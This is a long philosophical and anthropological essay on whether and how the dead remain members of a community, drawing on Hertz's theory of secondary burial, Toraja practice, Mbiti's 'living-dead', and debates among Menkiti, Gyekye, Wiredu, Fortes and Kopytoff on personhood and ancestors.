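# Ancestors and the dead as members of the community of persons

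## What it means to count the dead as persons

In many societies a person who dies remains a member of the community for years, and sometimes permanently. Relatives feed her, ask her advice, move her bones, obey her or fear her, and believe they owe her at least some of this. Anthropologists have described such practices in Africa, China, Madagascar and Indonesia, among other places. Some of the dead become ancestors, meaning that their descendants recognise them as still having claims or authority. Many others never do, but still receive food and company for a while. Western philosophers have worked on a related question, whether a person's interests can survive her death.

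Alfrida Lantong's heart stopped in 2012. Seven years later she was lying in a coffin in her family's house in the highlands of Sulawesi, Indonesia, and her relatives still visited her, talked to her and brought her three meals a day. Her son Mesak explained why in a report by the photojournalists Tommy Trenchard and Aurélie Marrier d'Unienville, carried by Michigan Public. He said the family would miss her, and that they should look after her now because she had looked after them all their lives. They also had not yet saved enough for the funeral, which he expected to cost more than a billion rupiah (about $73,800).

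When the family sets down the plate, they may mean that she is still somebody who can be hungry or pleased, that she still belongs to the household, with a room and mealtimes, or that they owe her a debt that her death did not cancel. Mesak's remarks best fit the second and third of these meanings. He also speaks of a journey that she will make to the realm of the soul, so he seems to think that she exists, but that leaves open whether she knows the food is there. The family can hardly expect her heart to start again, since they are saving up to bury her. Their people, the Toraja, call someone in her condition *to makula'*, a sick person, but they may use the term out of courtesy, so it does not settle what they believe.

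### Four endings

The English word "death" covers four endings that need not happen together. Bodily life ends when a person's body permanently stops working. Existence ends when the person is no longer there, with or without a body. Social membership ends when other people stop keeping a place for her, such as a seat at meals, a marriage or an office. Moral standing ends when others can no longer owe her anything for her own sake.

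On her family's account, Alfrida Lantong has lost bodily life and nothing else. Existence can go first too, at least on some views. Someone who thinks that a person is essentially a mind will say of a patient in an irreversible coma that she has gone, although her heart beats on. Her husband is still her husband, and the nurses may still feel that they owe it to her to draw the curtain. (Whether they can owe anything to someone who has gone is the puzzle behind the philosophy of posthumous interests.)

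A person can stop belonging to a community while continuing to exist. The French sociologist Robert Hertz (1928), in *Sociologie religieuse et folklore*, a posthumous collection that opens with his 1907 essay on death, reports that among the Dayak peoples of Borneo the closest mourners sometimes spent months shut in a corner of the house, sitting still and seeing no one from outside. They had no ordinary place in the community until their neighbours took them back with a banquet. The dead could also lose their place. An observer whom Hertz cites says that after the last funeral feast the Dayaks and the spirits of their dead forget each other, and in that case the spirits go on existing without belonging to the community of the living.

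At the feast Hertz describes, the male relatives of the dead speared prisoners or slaves tied to a post and greeted their screams with joyful shouts. The victims were alive, and their souls would even have a place in the town of the dead as servants, but the relatives acted as though the victims had no moral standing and were owed nothing.

Whether the dead are members of a community, whether they still exist, and whether they have moral standing are separate questions. A community makes its own members, so if a household keeps a place for a dead relative, she has one. Whether she still exists is a matter of fact, even if nobody can check it. A whole community can be wrong about moral standing, by denying it to a slave or, conceivably, by granting it to someone who no longer exists to have it. We can therefore learn a good deal about membership from a full description of a funeral, and find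 evidence of what people believe about existence, but the description alone can't show what anyone owes the dead.

### Hertz's theory of death as a passage

Hertz thought that much of the world did not share the view, general in his own society, that death happens in an instant. On that view, the two or three days before a burial serve only to make arrangements and summon relatives. He based his case on reports about Indonesia, especially about the Olo Ngadju (now usually Ngaju), a Dayak people of south-eastern Borneo.

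Among them, death took years. Relatives first put the corpse in a temporary place. The corpse of a chief or a rich man might stay in the house, in a coffin sealed with resin. Others were put in a miniature house on posts or on a roofed platform, often deep in the forest. The remains usually stayed there for about two years, but sometimes for four, six or even ten. The family then held a great feast, the Tiwah, at which they moved the remains to a collective ossuary. Anthropologists call this later handling of the remains secondary burial.

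Hertz's main claim is that the body, the soul and the mourners are all in the same condition while they wait for the final rite, which releases them all. The body is decaying, and people fear it as a source of further deaths, so they seal the coffin and drain it through a bamboo tube. The soul has reached the town of souls but has no settled place there. It is homesick, comes back to watch over its coffin, and makes relatives ill if they neglect it. The mourners are unclean and live under prohibitions. Distant kin are released after a few days, but a widow, a parent or a child waits as long as the corpse does. At the final rite, the Tiwah, the dry bones go to their final house while priestesses sing the soul into the company of its ancestors, and the mourners bathe, change their clothes and rejoin the others at the table.

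Until the final burial and its feast, the dead person has not finished dying, and people act accordingly. The Olo Maanjan, neighbours of the Ngaju, twice a day brought the usual meal to a corpse kept in the house. In Sarawak, a widow who took a lover before the feast was punished for adultery as if her husband were alive. On Timor, nobody could formally name a dead ruler's successor before the final burial, because the ruler was only "asleep in his house". The wait could last thirty years.

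Hertz explains why decay, the soul's journey and mourning proceed together partly by citing a belief he took to be widespread, that a thing must perish in this world to appear in the other, so a new body forms as the old one decays. He argues that the closest mourners share the dead person's state because they are, socially, almost one with him. His explanation rests on the view that a group has invested something of itself in each member and cannot withdraw it at once. Chénier (2009), in *Bones, people and communities*, a review of research on secondary burial, takes this to be the centre of the theory: a death is an affront to the group's continuity, and people respond with a ritual that turns the lost individual into a permanent part of a collective.

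Hertz's argument has a weakness, which he partly admits. If decay determines the timing, the family should hold the feast when the bones are dry. Among the Ngaju, his model case, waiting for the bones to dry is a less prominent motive, and the expense of the feast accounts for much of the delay. He draws the rule from other peoples in the region and treats the cost as a secondary cause that lengthens the wait.

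### Later fieldwork

Hertz worked from books in the British Museum, so his theory had to be tested by people who attended funerals. Venbrux (2007), in *Robert Hertz's seminal essay and mortuary rites in the Pacific region*, finds that studies from places as far apart as Greece and Japan still support it. He was introducing a journal issue for the essay's centenary and is sympathetic to Hertz, but some of the fieldwork he presents is persuasive. Among the Korafe of Papua New Guinea, Elisabetta Gnecchi-Ruscone found that women's laments and gestures symbolically give birth to a new ancestor. The body becomes relics, the spirit changes its status, and the same laments and gestures help the survivors through their grief. Hertz did not study the Korafe, but this is close to what he would have predicted.

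In the Massim region, also in Papua New Guinea, colonial rule and missions ended exhumation and secondary burial. Yet John Liep found that the exchanges of food, money and valuables after a death remain the region's main cultural concern. So the social part of the passage can continue when nobody handles the bones any more.

*Death Among the Rungus of Sabah, Malaysia* (Appell and Appell 2003) draws on the Appells' residence with the Rungus, farmers in northern Borneo. The Rungus bury a corpse quickly and never touch it again. They regard death as instantaneous and do not treat the body's decay as a model for the state of the soul. A Rungus person has several souls, with different fates, and also spiritual counterparts, one of which lives in the family's longhouse apartment. After the person dies, this counterpart goes on protecting the relatives until they move house and leave it behind.

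The Rungus dead do not depart at once. Their souls linger at the edge of society, longing for their families and trying to lure the living after them, and in rite after rite the living beg them to go. Hertz's theory links the corpse to the soul, and the Rungus do not. But their dead do depart slowly, with effort from the living, and on this evidence that half of the theory is better supported.

E. E. Evans-Pritchard, as Venbrux reports, complained that Hertz disregarded negative cases and explained away contrary developments. The complaint is fair. The Olo Maanjan, for instance, ended mourning on the forty-ninth day, long before the final feast. Hertz took this for a later softening of an older custom, though he conceded that history could probably not prove it. Sergei Kan thought that Hertz's legacy hindered the study of emotion because it treated grief as largely a social product. *Celebrations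 of Death*, by the anthropologists Peter Metcalf and Richard Huntington, warns more generally that the variety of funeral customs may not come from any one original pattern, and *Being with the Dead* repeats this warning.

### Duties to the dead and duties about them

Suppose a man promises his neighbour to water her roses. His duty concerns the roses, but he owes it to her. If he lets them wither, he wrongs her, and she can release him from the promise. The dead can be in the position of the neighbour or of the roses. A family that sets out a plate of rice for a dead ancestor may owe this to the ancestor, or may owe it to someone else, as a duty that only concerns the ancestor.

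Mesak puts his mother, Alfrida, in both positions. He says she looked after the family, which is a reason to owe her something. But he also says, "The community would not respect us if we did a small funeral." That is a reason to owe the neighbours a large funeral, or to want one for the family's own sake. If Alfrida had asked for a modest burial, her request might well have released her children from what they owe her, but it would have done little to keep the neighbours' respect.

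Whether the dead can release the living from a duty is a useful sign of whether people think they owe it to the dead or only that it concerns them. Hertz mentions the islands of Luang and Sermata, in eastern Indonesia, where mourners could not leave their village even to collect what the funeral feast required. After about two months they called in a priest to ask whether the dead man would let them go. If he refused, they waited another four or six months and asked again. The mourners evidently thought they owed the dead man a duty that he could waive. A Rungus widow, by contrast, carries a dangerous pollution, and kin and neighbours may fall ill and die if nobody performs the rites to remove it. Her duty to undergo the rites concerns her dead husband, but she seems to owe it to her kin and neighbours.

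A family that feeds a soul only because it fears the soul will send sickness is being prudent, and need not think it owes the soul anything. Hertz found pity and fear so mixed in his reports that he thought it pointless to ask which came first. He was probably right about the origins, but the difference between fearing a soul and owing it something still matters for moral standing, because only someone with standing can be wronged by neglect.

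### Five questions for every case

The following questions separate one way of counting the dead from another.

1. Does the dead person exist now?
2. What can she want?
3. Can her wants change?
4. Who speaks for her?
5. When does her membership end?

The Ngaju believe that the dead still exist, though Hertz's sources disagreed over the details. One missionary, Braches, held that the priests had made up the heavenly town and that Dayaks generally believed the soul stayed near the bones. Hertz thought the song and the ossuary expressed one belief in two forms. On either account, the living can feed the dead.

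On the Ngaju view, the dead want food and company, and above all they want their funeral feast. Dying Dayaks begged their relatives not to put it off. The wish for the feast begins in life, and the Ngaju hold that the dead still have it and can make people ill to press for it. Someone who thinks the dead no longer exist can accept only that the wish begins in life, and has to explain how it can still matter when nobody is left to have it.

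A dead woman's temper, at least, does change. Before the feast her soul is lonely and remembers old wrongs; afterwards it generally leaves the family in peace. Whether the dead can also change their minds matters a great deal for the authority of last wishes. If they can, what a woman asked for in life is good evidence of what she wants now, but a later message might overrule it. If they cannot, her relatives may still misread her wishes, but she will not revise them.

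A living person has to deliver any such message, and that person may have something to gain. On Luang and Sermata it was a priest. Chénier gives a more worldly example from Rome, where leading families kept wax masks of their ancestors and brought them out at elections and funerals. This helped descendants who were seeking office, though the ancestors had no say in which descendants they helped.

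The dead can lose their membership gradually. On the island of Roti, near Timor, the decay of a palm leaf marked this loss. According to Hertz's sources, the family cut the leaf to a set pattern, sprinkled it with the blood of a sacrificed animal, gave it the dead person's name and hung it under the roof beside the older ones. Inside the house they sacrificed only to those who still had a leaf. When worms and wear had destroyed a leaf, nobody replaced it, and the dead person received offerings outdoors instead. Eventually the person's soul merged with the common ancestors of the village, who were still worshipped, but no longer under that person's name.

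## Mbiti's living-dead

The Kenyan theologian John Mbiti (1931–2019) described communities in which how long the dead keep their place in the family depends on human memory, rather than on a palm leaf as on Roti. In *African Religions and Philosophy* (1969), he used the term "living-dead" for dead people whom someone who knew them still remembers by name. The living-dead belong to their families and take part in family life. Once no one who knew them remembers them by name, they become nameless spirits.

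Mbiti belonged to the Akamba, or Kamba, people of Kenya. He took a doctorate at Cambridge in 1963, became an Anglican priest and taught at Makerere University in Uganda. *Mbiti, John Samuel*, a tribute by the theologian Francis Anekwe Oborji in the Dictionary of African Christian Biography, presents the book as a challenge to Christians who thought traditional African religious ideas "demonic and anti-Christian". Several publishers turned the book down.

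### Sasa and Zamani

Mbiti's account of death follows from his account of time. He thought that in traditional Africa time consists of events, so a period when nothing happens hardly counts as time. In his thesis he divided time using two Kikamba words, *mituki* and *tene*, which he later replaced with the Swahili words Sasa and Zamani.

Sasa is the time people live in. It covers what is about to happen, what is happening now, and what people have lived through and can remember. Zamani is the deep past, which Mbiti called "the graveyard of time". The two overlap, and events move backwards from Sasa into Zamani. An old woman has a longer Sasa than her grandson because she remembers more, and the community has a longer one than either. Moreau's *A Critique of John Mbiti's Understanding of the African Concept of Time* compares this view of time to that of a man standing in a river, facing downstream.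 He sees the water around him and the water that has gone past, and he waits for the rest to reach him.

Mbiti supported the division with a list of nine verb tenses. According to Simuț's *Patterns of Ecodomy in Indigenous African Religions* (2016), the tenses from the far future to yesterday's past belong to Sasa, and those from the immediate past backwards belong to Zamani. The events of the last day or so therefore belong to both.

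For Mbiti, a person who dies moves into the past as an event does, but more slowly. As long as somebody who knew her remembers her by name, she is one of the living-dead and has what he calls personal immortality. He says families attend to their living-dead for up to four or five generations. When the last person who knew her dies, her death is complete, and she is "no longer a human being but a spirit, a thing". Mbiti calls this condition collective immortality. The spirits continue to exist, but nobody knows them individually. Resane (2025), in *John Mbiti*, reports that on this account they lose their sex and finally their humanness.

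Mbiti wanted writers to give up the word "ancestors" because Western authors used it for both the remembered and the forgotten dead. The word is also a poor fit for those of the living-dead who have no descendants, such as a boy who died at ten and whose sister still remembers him.

### One death, from 1950 to 2021

Suppose a Kamba woman named Mwende dies in 1950, aged seventy. She leaves a son born in 1905, a granddaughter born in 1930 and a great-grandson, Kioko, born in 1944, who remembers her giving him porridge. In 1952 the family has another girl and names her Mwende.

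The son, who dies in 1974, is the last person who remembers Mwende as a young mother. The granddaughter dies in 2008. Kioko knew Mwende only as an old woman, but his Sasa still reaches back to the 1940s, and one person who knew her is enough to keep her among the living-dead. He belongs to the fourth generation, counting Mwende's own as the first, which fits Mbiti's figure. When he dies in 2021, nobody is left whose Sasa includes her, and her death is complete, 71 years after her heart stopped.

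The younger Mwende, who is sixty-nine by then, bears her great-grandmother's name and has probably heard Kioko's stories. Mbiti defines one of the living-dead as "alive in the memory of those who knew him in his life", and on that definition her memory doesn't count, because she was born two years too late to have known her great-grandmother. But he also says that a person whose death is complete "is no longer remembered by name", and in 2021 the family still remembers the name. He seems to have assumed that a name is forgotten when the last person who knew its bearer dies, but a family that passes names down can remember it for longer.

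The Standard, a Kenyan newspaper, summarises Mbiti's idea using acquaintance as the test of who counts among the living-dead. This gives a definite date for when a person stops being one of them, but much then depends on whether Kioko, at six, was old enough to remember her. Anyone who would use living memory as a cut-off for counting the interests of the dead faces the same difficulty.

### What the living and the dead do for each other

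Mbiti calls the living-dead bilingual because they speak both the language of the spirits and that of the family they have left. They come back to ask how everyone is, and may warn the family of danger or rebuke relatives who have ignored their instructions. They come mostly in dreams. They appear especially to the oldest family members and, Simuț adds, never to children.

So Mwende's wants can change after she dies. If her grandchildren start a quarrel in 1960, she can hear of it and be annoyed. Kioko would learn of her annoyance from his elders, who might have their own views about the quarrel. An old man's seniority lets him receive her messages, and it also gives him authority over the people who have to take his word for them.

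The family gives her food and drink, some of it as libations poured on the ground. Mbiti took these as symbols of fellowship and remembrance, and denied that they were worship. Simuț reports that the scholar Anthony Ephirim-Donkor holds that people do worship ancestors. The Ghanaian philosopher Kwame Gyekye agrees with Mbiti, while Adésuyì (2025), in *The Elusive Ontological Status of the Ancestors*, thinks that many African peoples worship their ancestors. If Mbiti is right, a libation for Mwende is more like the meals that Mesak's family brought to his mother in Sulawesi than like a sacrifice to a god.

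A family can also give the dead person a namesake. The anthropologist Naidu (2012) reports in *'Transcendent' Genealogical and Kinship Relations* that people in some African communities believe an ancestor goes on living in a descendant who carries his name. She also describes a widespread belief that an ancestor survives only if descendants keep communicating with him through prayers and offerings. This is a stricter condition than the one in Mbiti's definition. If Kioko had given up libations in 1980 but still remembered Mwende, Mwende would remain one of Mbiti's living-dead until 2021, but according to the belief Naidu describes, she might not have survived that long.

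On this view, anyone who dies without descendants risks losing their personal immortality. Mbiti calls marriage "a duty, religious and ontological", meaning that it bears on a person's existence, and he says that having children is the sure way to keep one's personal immortality. The Yoruba singer Odolaye Aremu, whom Adésuyì quotes, said in 1977 that a child is the antidote to death, although people say there is none. Adésuyì adds that a man who dies childless at a hundred will probably not become an ancestor, while a man who dies at thirty-five and leaves children qualifies.

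Memory alone doesn't explain why childlessness matters so much. If Mwende had been childless, a neighbour's boy born in 1944 could have remembered her for as long as Kioko did. But according to Naidu, only an ancestor's own descendants need to pay attention to that ancestor. A childless woman could therefore be remembered for seventy years without anyone having a duty to feed her, listen to her or name a daughter after her. A ruler may be an exception, since according to Adésuyì the wider community will remember a childless emperor.

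### A being or a memory

Mbiti defines the living-dead as dead people who are alive in the memory of those who knew them. Taken literally, this means that Mwende exists in Kioko's memory, and that when he tells his children she is still with them, he is talking about his own memory.

Adésuyì, a philosopher at Adekunle Ajasin University in Nigeria, presses the point. Nobody can prove or disprove that there is a place where the ancestors live. People who claim that ancestors exist therefore appeal to the memory of the survivors. But by about the fifth or sixth generation, descendants no longer know that the person ever lived. Stories told in the wider community last no better, since the tellers die too and may have got the stories wrong in the first place. If being an ancestor rests on being remembered, nobody stays an ancestor, and Adésuyì concludes that the status is "elusive" and even "pseudo".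 He thinks this is serious because people depend on their ancestors for guidance and protection, and follow their rules. (By "collective immortality" he means that a whole community remembers someone's deeds. For Mbiti it is the condition of spirits whom nobody remembers individually.)

The best reply is that a status can be temporary and depend entirely on someone else without casting doubt on the existence of the person who has it. A wife becomes a widow the moment her husband dies, even if she is in another country and hasn't heard. Her being a wife depended on him, but her existence didn't. Mbiti can say the same of Mwende. Kioko's death turns her from one of the living-dead into a spirit, and she could hardly become a spirit if she had only ever been his memory. The visits also suggest that she is more than a memory, since a memory can't warn Kioko of a danger he knows nothing about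 or speak a language he has never learned. On this reading, memory determines whether Mwende is still a member of the family, not whether she exists.

However, I see no way for Mbiti to use this reply without further argument, because the widow is still a human being and he says Mwende is not.

If Kioko's death can take away Mwende's humanness, then either memory sustains more of her than the reply allows for, or being human consists partly in having a place among other people. The second option fits Mbiti's best-known maxim, "I am, because we are", and the philosopher Ifeanyi Menkiti later built a theory of personhood on that idea. On this view, Mwende would stop being a person because no "we" includes her any longer, although something that was once Mwende would still exist.

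None of this is evidence that the living-dead exist. Balogun's *In Defense of the "Living-Dead" in Traditional African Thought* (2009) argues that the belief is rational within the Yoruba conceptual scheme and encourages people to live morally. Its moral influence may be a good reason to value the belief, but a false belief could have the same effect. Adésuyì is right that nobody can check whether the belief is true, though the same goes for most accounts of an afterlife.

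### Does the account hold for Africa?

Mbiti based his thesis on the verb tenses of Kikamba and the myths of one people, the Akamba. He later extended its conclusions to all of traditional Africa, relying on what others had written about peoples south of the Sahara, but the tenses he set out in detail still came from Kikamba and Kikuyu, both Kenyan languages. Moreau accepts the account for those two peoples but points out that Africa has about a thousand languages. Before Moreau, the Nigerian theologian Byang Kato had denied that Akamba concepts were universal, citing scholars from other peoples, two of whom had worked closely with Mbiti. The Maasai, also of East Africa, are an exception, since they presume that nothing follows death and have no belief in ancestral spirits.

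Mbiti was aware of the variety, and in his first edition he wrote "religions" in the plural to acknowledge it. In the second, he explained that he had come to prefer the singular because it brought out a "potential unity (not uniformity)". Moreau admits that he had done far less research than Mbiti. Other studies give Mbiti's account some support. Albert Dalfovo found that among the Lugbara, the names of individual ancestors fade into a collective memory. John Burton says that the Atuot of southern Sudan meet the living-dead most often in dreams. Beliefs like those Mbiti described are evidently not limited to the Kamba, but he was not justified in attributing them to the whole continent.

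Mbiti's account of time has fared worse. He claimed that traditional African time has a long past, a present and "virtually no future", because what has not happened is not yet time. Events that are sure to come make up only "potential time", and the future tenses he examined reach two years ahead at most. Moreau objects that boys looked forward eagerly to their initiation and that families had to plan for a son's bride-price. Mbiti himself, in *Concepts of God in Africa*, lists divine names such as "The Eternal One". Kato quotes a Jaba proverb used to warn naughty people that their graves will burn.

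In the Dictionary of African Christian Biography, Oborji defends Mbiti by arguing that he called the future virtual only because it had not yet happened, and that none of his critics has produced anything comparable to his pioneering work. The second point does not answer a counterexample. The first is fair, since people can think about a future that is not yet real. But even the milder claim that people think mainly about what has already happened is hard to reconcile with what Mbiti says about marriage. A woman who has children so that somebody will remember her is planning for decades after her death. If Mwende married in about 1900 with this in mind, she was thinking about a time well after 1950.

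A reader can reject Mbiti's theory of time, including what he says about the future, and still accept that the dead lose their place among the living-dead when the last people who knew them die. According to Simuț's summary, the tenses that belong to Sasa reach back no further than yesterday, yet the living-dead remain in Sasa for generations. Kioko's memory, much more than verb tense, kept Mwende there.

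In *African Religions in Western Scholarship*, the Ugandan writer Okot p'Bitek criticised scholars like Mbiti for describing African beliefs through Christian and Greek concepts, which made African gods appear omnipotent, omnipresent and eternal. According to Resane, he thought that ordinary Africans in the countryside would not recognise their own religion in these descriptions. Moreau, a critic who, unlike p'Bitek, has Christian commitments, similarly doubts that Sasa and Zamani, as Mbiti defines them, are categories that a traditional African would offer.

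Oborji replies that Mbiti never equated the two religions and knew that some Christian ideas, such as the Trinity, were new to Africans. But Oborji also says that God used African religion to prepare people for the Christian message, which is unlikely to have reassured p'Bitek. Mounga (2015) is more persuasive in *Le futur est dans le passé*. She grants that Mbiti used the concepts of Western philosophy, but sees them as his way of sharing an African understanding of time with others.

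P'Bitek's charge applies to some of Mbiti's vocabulary for the dead. "Immortality" is an odd word for something that Mwende loses after seventy-one years. The belief itself, though, is not very Christian. Mbiti reports no final judgement and no resurrection: "One is simply gathered to one's forefathers, and that is about all." As a theologian he found this unsatisfying, and compared an account of last things that has no goal to a house without furniture. If he had been remaking African belief to suit his faith, he would probably have added a goal.

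## Personhood that is earned and can fade

In "Person and Community in African Traditional Thought" (1984), the Nigerian philosopher Ifeanyi Menkiti built a theory of personhood on Mbiti's maxim. He held that a human being is not yet a person at the start of life and may stop being a person some time after death.

### Menkiti's argument

Menkiti's first premise is that, for Africans, the community takes precedence over any individual's life history. He infers that the community makes somebody a person, and that no quality she has in isolation, such as reason, will or memory, could do so. Being born to human parents is therefore not enough, and she has to achieve personhood by carrying out the duties of her positions in life, such as daughter, mother or elder. People do this to different extents, so personhood comes in degrees, and some people fail at it. It also grows with age, because an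 older person has usually taken on more duties and has a more mature ethical sense.

Personhood can keep growing after death. In *Ancestral Existence and the Mind's Afterlife*, Flikschuh reads Menkiti as holding that a small child just taking on responsibilities is minimally a person, and that an ancestor is a person to the fullest degree. On that reading, Mwende, the Kamba woman who died in 1950, could have been more fully a person in 1960 than on her wedding day. But Menkiti follows Mbiti in thinking that the dead stop being persons once they are nameless.

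He found a sign of this in grammar. Speakers of English and many other languages can call a baby "it", but not an adult, which he took to mean that the baby is not yet a person. He thought the pronoun also fitted the nameless dead, since they have lost contact with the human community.

The best-known reply to Menkiti is Kwame Gyekye's *Person and community in African thought* (2002). Gyekye agrees that the community comes first, in the sense that people are born into one and can't develop outside it. But he rightly denies that Menkiti's conclusions about personhood follow. Children learn to speak only from other people, but this doesn't mean those people decide who has the capacity for speech.

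The argument from pronouns works poorly in Akan, the Ghanaian language that Gyekye discusses most. Akan uses the same pronoun for a man, a woman or a dog, and a different one for a book. If sharing a pronoun with animals showed that babies were not persons, it would show the same about elders. Ga-Dangme, also spoken in Ghana, uses the same pronoun even for stones. Gyekye is understandably surprised that anyone would draw conclusions about African thought from English grammar.

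Menkiti also pointed out that African communities mourn an old person elaborately and a child hardly at all. Gyekye answers that many old people get poor funerals, because mourners judge what the dead person achieved and contributed. He says the Akan restrain their grief for a child partly because they fear that too much grief will make the mother infertile or drive the child too far away to be born again. A child whom grief can drive away is presumably still somebody, so if Gyekye is right, the custom counts against Menkiti.

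Gyekye's more general argument is weaker. He says that whoever acquires habits and status must already be a person, so personhood can't be one of the things acquired. But a student who becomes a doctor existed before she was one. Menkiti can likewise say that a human being exists first and becomes a person later, as an acorn becomes an oak (Flikschuh's comparison). Gyekye does better when he quotes Menkiti's own description of what people attain, "a widened maturity of ethical sense". A moral sense is a capacity of individuals that the community can train but did not create, and infants already have the potential for it.

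### Wiredu's two levels

The Akan say that a cruel or selfish man is not a person (*onnye nipa*). Gyekye takes this as moral criticism that presupposes the man is a person, since people expect kindness only from someone capable of it. Another Ghanaian philosopher, Kwasi Wiredu, takes it more literally. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Akan Philosophy of the Person* describes their disagreement. Wiredu points out that *onipa* can mean either a member of the human species or someone who has earned a special standing. Unlike membership in the species, which is all or nothing, this standing comes in degrees.

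Unlike Menkiti's scale as Gyekye presents it, Wiredu's has a floor. Every human being has an *okra*, a soul that the Akan regard as a divine spark, and is therefore entitled to basic respect and some unconditional rights. An adult who does nothing for his family or neighbours can sink to that level but no lower. The ancestors are at the top of the scale. People who have lived a full life and excelled in it receive what Wiredu calls a "ticket" to the ancestral world, from which they guard the living and serve as moral examples.

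Gyekye treats graded personhood and reincarnation more as a moral story than as a description of what persons are. He compares it with the social contract, which also motivates people whether or not anyone ever agreed to it. His theory of the person therefore does not depend on whether ancestors exist.

The three philosophers would give Mwende different standing after her death. For Menkiti, she is a person until she becomes nameless, in 2021 at the earliest, and then an "it". Gyekye's theory implies that she can lose only status by being forgotten. If she still exists in 2021, she is as much a person as she was in 1950. If she doesn't, his theory doesn't explain how anyone could owe her something. Wiredu's two levels suggest that she may stop serving as an example when nobody remembers what she did, but would keep her claim to basic respect for as long as her *okra* lasts.

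Calling the nameless dead "it", as Menkiti does, does not have to mean that nobody owes them anything. A being can have moral standing without being a person in his demanding sense, as most people would say a baby does. Some of his defenders credit both infants and the nameless dead with a depersonalised kind of moral standing, and add that the nameless dead, unlike infants, were once valued members of the community. This amendment is sensible, but it bases the standing of the long dead on what they once were, and no longer on whether anyone remembers them.

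### What is left to be a person

Menkiti's view also needs an account of what an ancestor is once her body has gone. In *Social Persons, Social Inequality and Social Death*, Oyowe argues that persons are social entities on Menkiti's theory. Flikschuh, replying to Oyowe's book *Menkiti's Moral Man*, reads Oyowe as holding that a living adult is both a natural human being and a social person. Similarly, a cowry shell is also money as long as people treat it as money. When the human being dies, the community can keep the social person in existence by continuing to treat her as a member.

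Flikschuh objects that this view gets the believer's reasons backwards. A woman pours a libation because she thinks her ancestors exist, and she doesn't think their existence depends on what the village intends. The view would also imply that a traveller could leave a society where there are ancestors and arrive in one where there are none. Flikschuh prefers to think of ancestors as possible non-material beings in the natural world, whom people infer from their effects, as physicists infer atoms. She claims only that the belief can be rational, but the comparison with atoms needs more work to support even that, because physicists have tested precise predictions about atoms.

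Oyowe could reply that people are often wrong about what makes their beliefs true. But his account has a more serious problem with moral standing. A country can abolish its currency without wronging the currency. If Mwende lasts only in the way that money does, her descendants could stop treating her as a person, and it is hard to see how that would wrong her.

### Ancestors and elders

Anthropologists had meanwhile been arguing about how a dead person becomes an ancestor. In *Some Reflections on Ancestor Worship in Africa* (1965), Meyer Fortes, who did his fieldwork among the Tallensi of northern Ghana, defines an ancestor as a named, dead forebear who has living descendants of the right kind. Death alone does not make anyone an ancestor, because the family also has to bring the dead man "back home again" with special rites. He receives regular service only after he has shown himself in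 his descendants' lives.

In Fortes's view, a man's authority as a parent is the part of him that survives as an ancestor. Fortes calls this authority a jural status, a position with socially recognised rights and duties. A Tallensi son is a legal minor while his father lives. He can sacrifice to his forefathers only after his father has died and joined them, and then he has to go through his father, whether or not the two of them got on.

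Fortes's clearest evidence that authority matters more than affection comes from the Ashanti, who trace descent through women. An Ashanti father brings up his children and is close to them, and they may honour his memory, but they do not worship him as an ancestor. They worship a man of their mother's lineage, such as her brother, and normally only if he held office. The lineage dedicates a stool to him and makes offerings there. The Ashanti are an Akan people, so this practice is hard to reconcile with Wiredu's picture of the ancestor as someone who excelled, unless the lineage reliably gave its offices to excellent people.

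An ancestor in Fortes's sense can remain one after everyone who knew him has died. A Tallensi lineage keeps its founder's name in its genealogy because the name distinguishes the lineage from its neighbours. By Mbiti's definition, the founder would have become a nameless spirit generations ago.

Igor Kopytoff thought that Fortes had the right idea but should have dropped the word "ancestor". In *Ancestors as Elders in Africa* (1971), he describes the Suku of what is now the south-western Democratic Republic of the Congo, who live in matrilineal groups of about thirty-five to forty people. They have no word for "ancestor". A man's *bambuta*, or elders, are all the members of his lineage who are older than he is, alive or dead.

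Before the big hunts of the dry season, every Suku man asks an elder for luck. The young ask the middle-aged, and the middle-aged ask the old. The oldest men can ask only the dead, so they go at night to a crossroads or the grave of someone older than themselves and put mushrooms, roots and palm wine in a small hole. They complain, scold and beg forgiveness just as the young men do with living elders. The Suku told Kopytoff that the two activities were identical. If the requests at the grave are ancestor worship, then the young men's requests to living elders are worship too, though an observer who sees only the old men will miss this. Jomo Kenyatta, later Kenya's first president, made a similar point about his own people, the Kikuyu, when he compared their gifts to the dead with the empty chair that a European family might leave at the table.

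Kopytoff concluded that an elder keeps the same authority after death. This would explain why the Tiv of Nigeria and the Nuer of Sudan have lineages but no ancestor worship, a question Fortes had left open. Age alone gives a Tiv or Nuer elder little power over younger people, so he has little authority to keep when he dies.

### The replies to Kopytoff

James Brain answered him in 1973, and Sangree endorsed Brain's criticism in *Youths as Elders and Infants as Ancestors* (1974). Brain restated it in *The authority of ancestors* (1982), an exchange with Ruel and Kopytoff. He says that Bantu languages may use words for "elder" or "grandfather" to refer to the dead, but the usual word for an ancestral spirit belongs to a different noun class from the words for living people and animals. Among the Luguru of Tanzania, an elder may have such a spirit, but he can't be one until he dies.

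The noun class in Brain's evidence marks the spirits as different from ordinary living people without reducing them to things. Because it also covers trees, rivers and the moon, the evidence may look like a better version of Menkiti's argument from "it". In Swahili, however, the class includes the words for a god and a prophet, and a prophet is certainly a person.

Calhoun, in *The Authority of Ancestors* (1980), defended Fortes on sociological grounds. Two Tallensi lineages work out how they are related by finding their nearest shared ancestor, so they need a particular dead man from whom both descend, not merely someone older. Calhoun adds that only the dead can have complete authority, because a living man acts on his own judgement and interests. He cites a young Suku man who, angry with his elders, sold one of his lineage's hunting areas to outsiders. The sale stood because the young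 man had been the oldest member present. Among the Tallensi, no living man could have acted for the lineage on his own, since the ancestor has the last word and the living have to establish his will in public.

The argument then turned to vocabulary in Kopytoff and Calhoun's *The authority of ancestors* (1981), an exchange of letters. Kopytoff showed that the Tallensi word *yaab*, which Calhoun translated as "ancestor", also covers living grandparents. The word *kpeem*, which Calhoun translated as "elder", has more to do with power than with age, since a chief is *kpeem* however young he is. Calhoun accepted for the sake of argument that one term might cover both the living and the dead, but denied that this settles how the society works.

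Kopytoff seems to have been right about the Suku, and right that "worship" is a poor word for a practice that includes scolding a dead uncle at a crossroads. But his general claim that elders simply keep their standing when they die fails for the Tallensi, as a case in Fortes's own essay shows. One of Fortes's friends was a wise and generous man whom the chief trusted as a councillor. He had no surviving sons, and people pitied him because, despite his standing, he was in danger of never becoming an ancestor.

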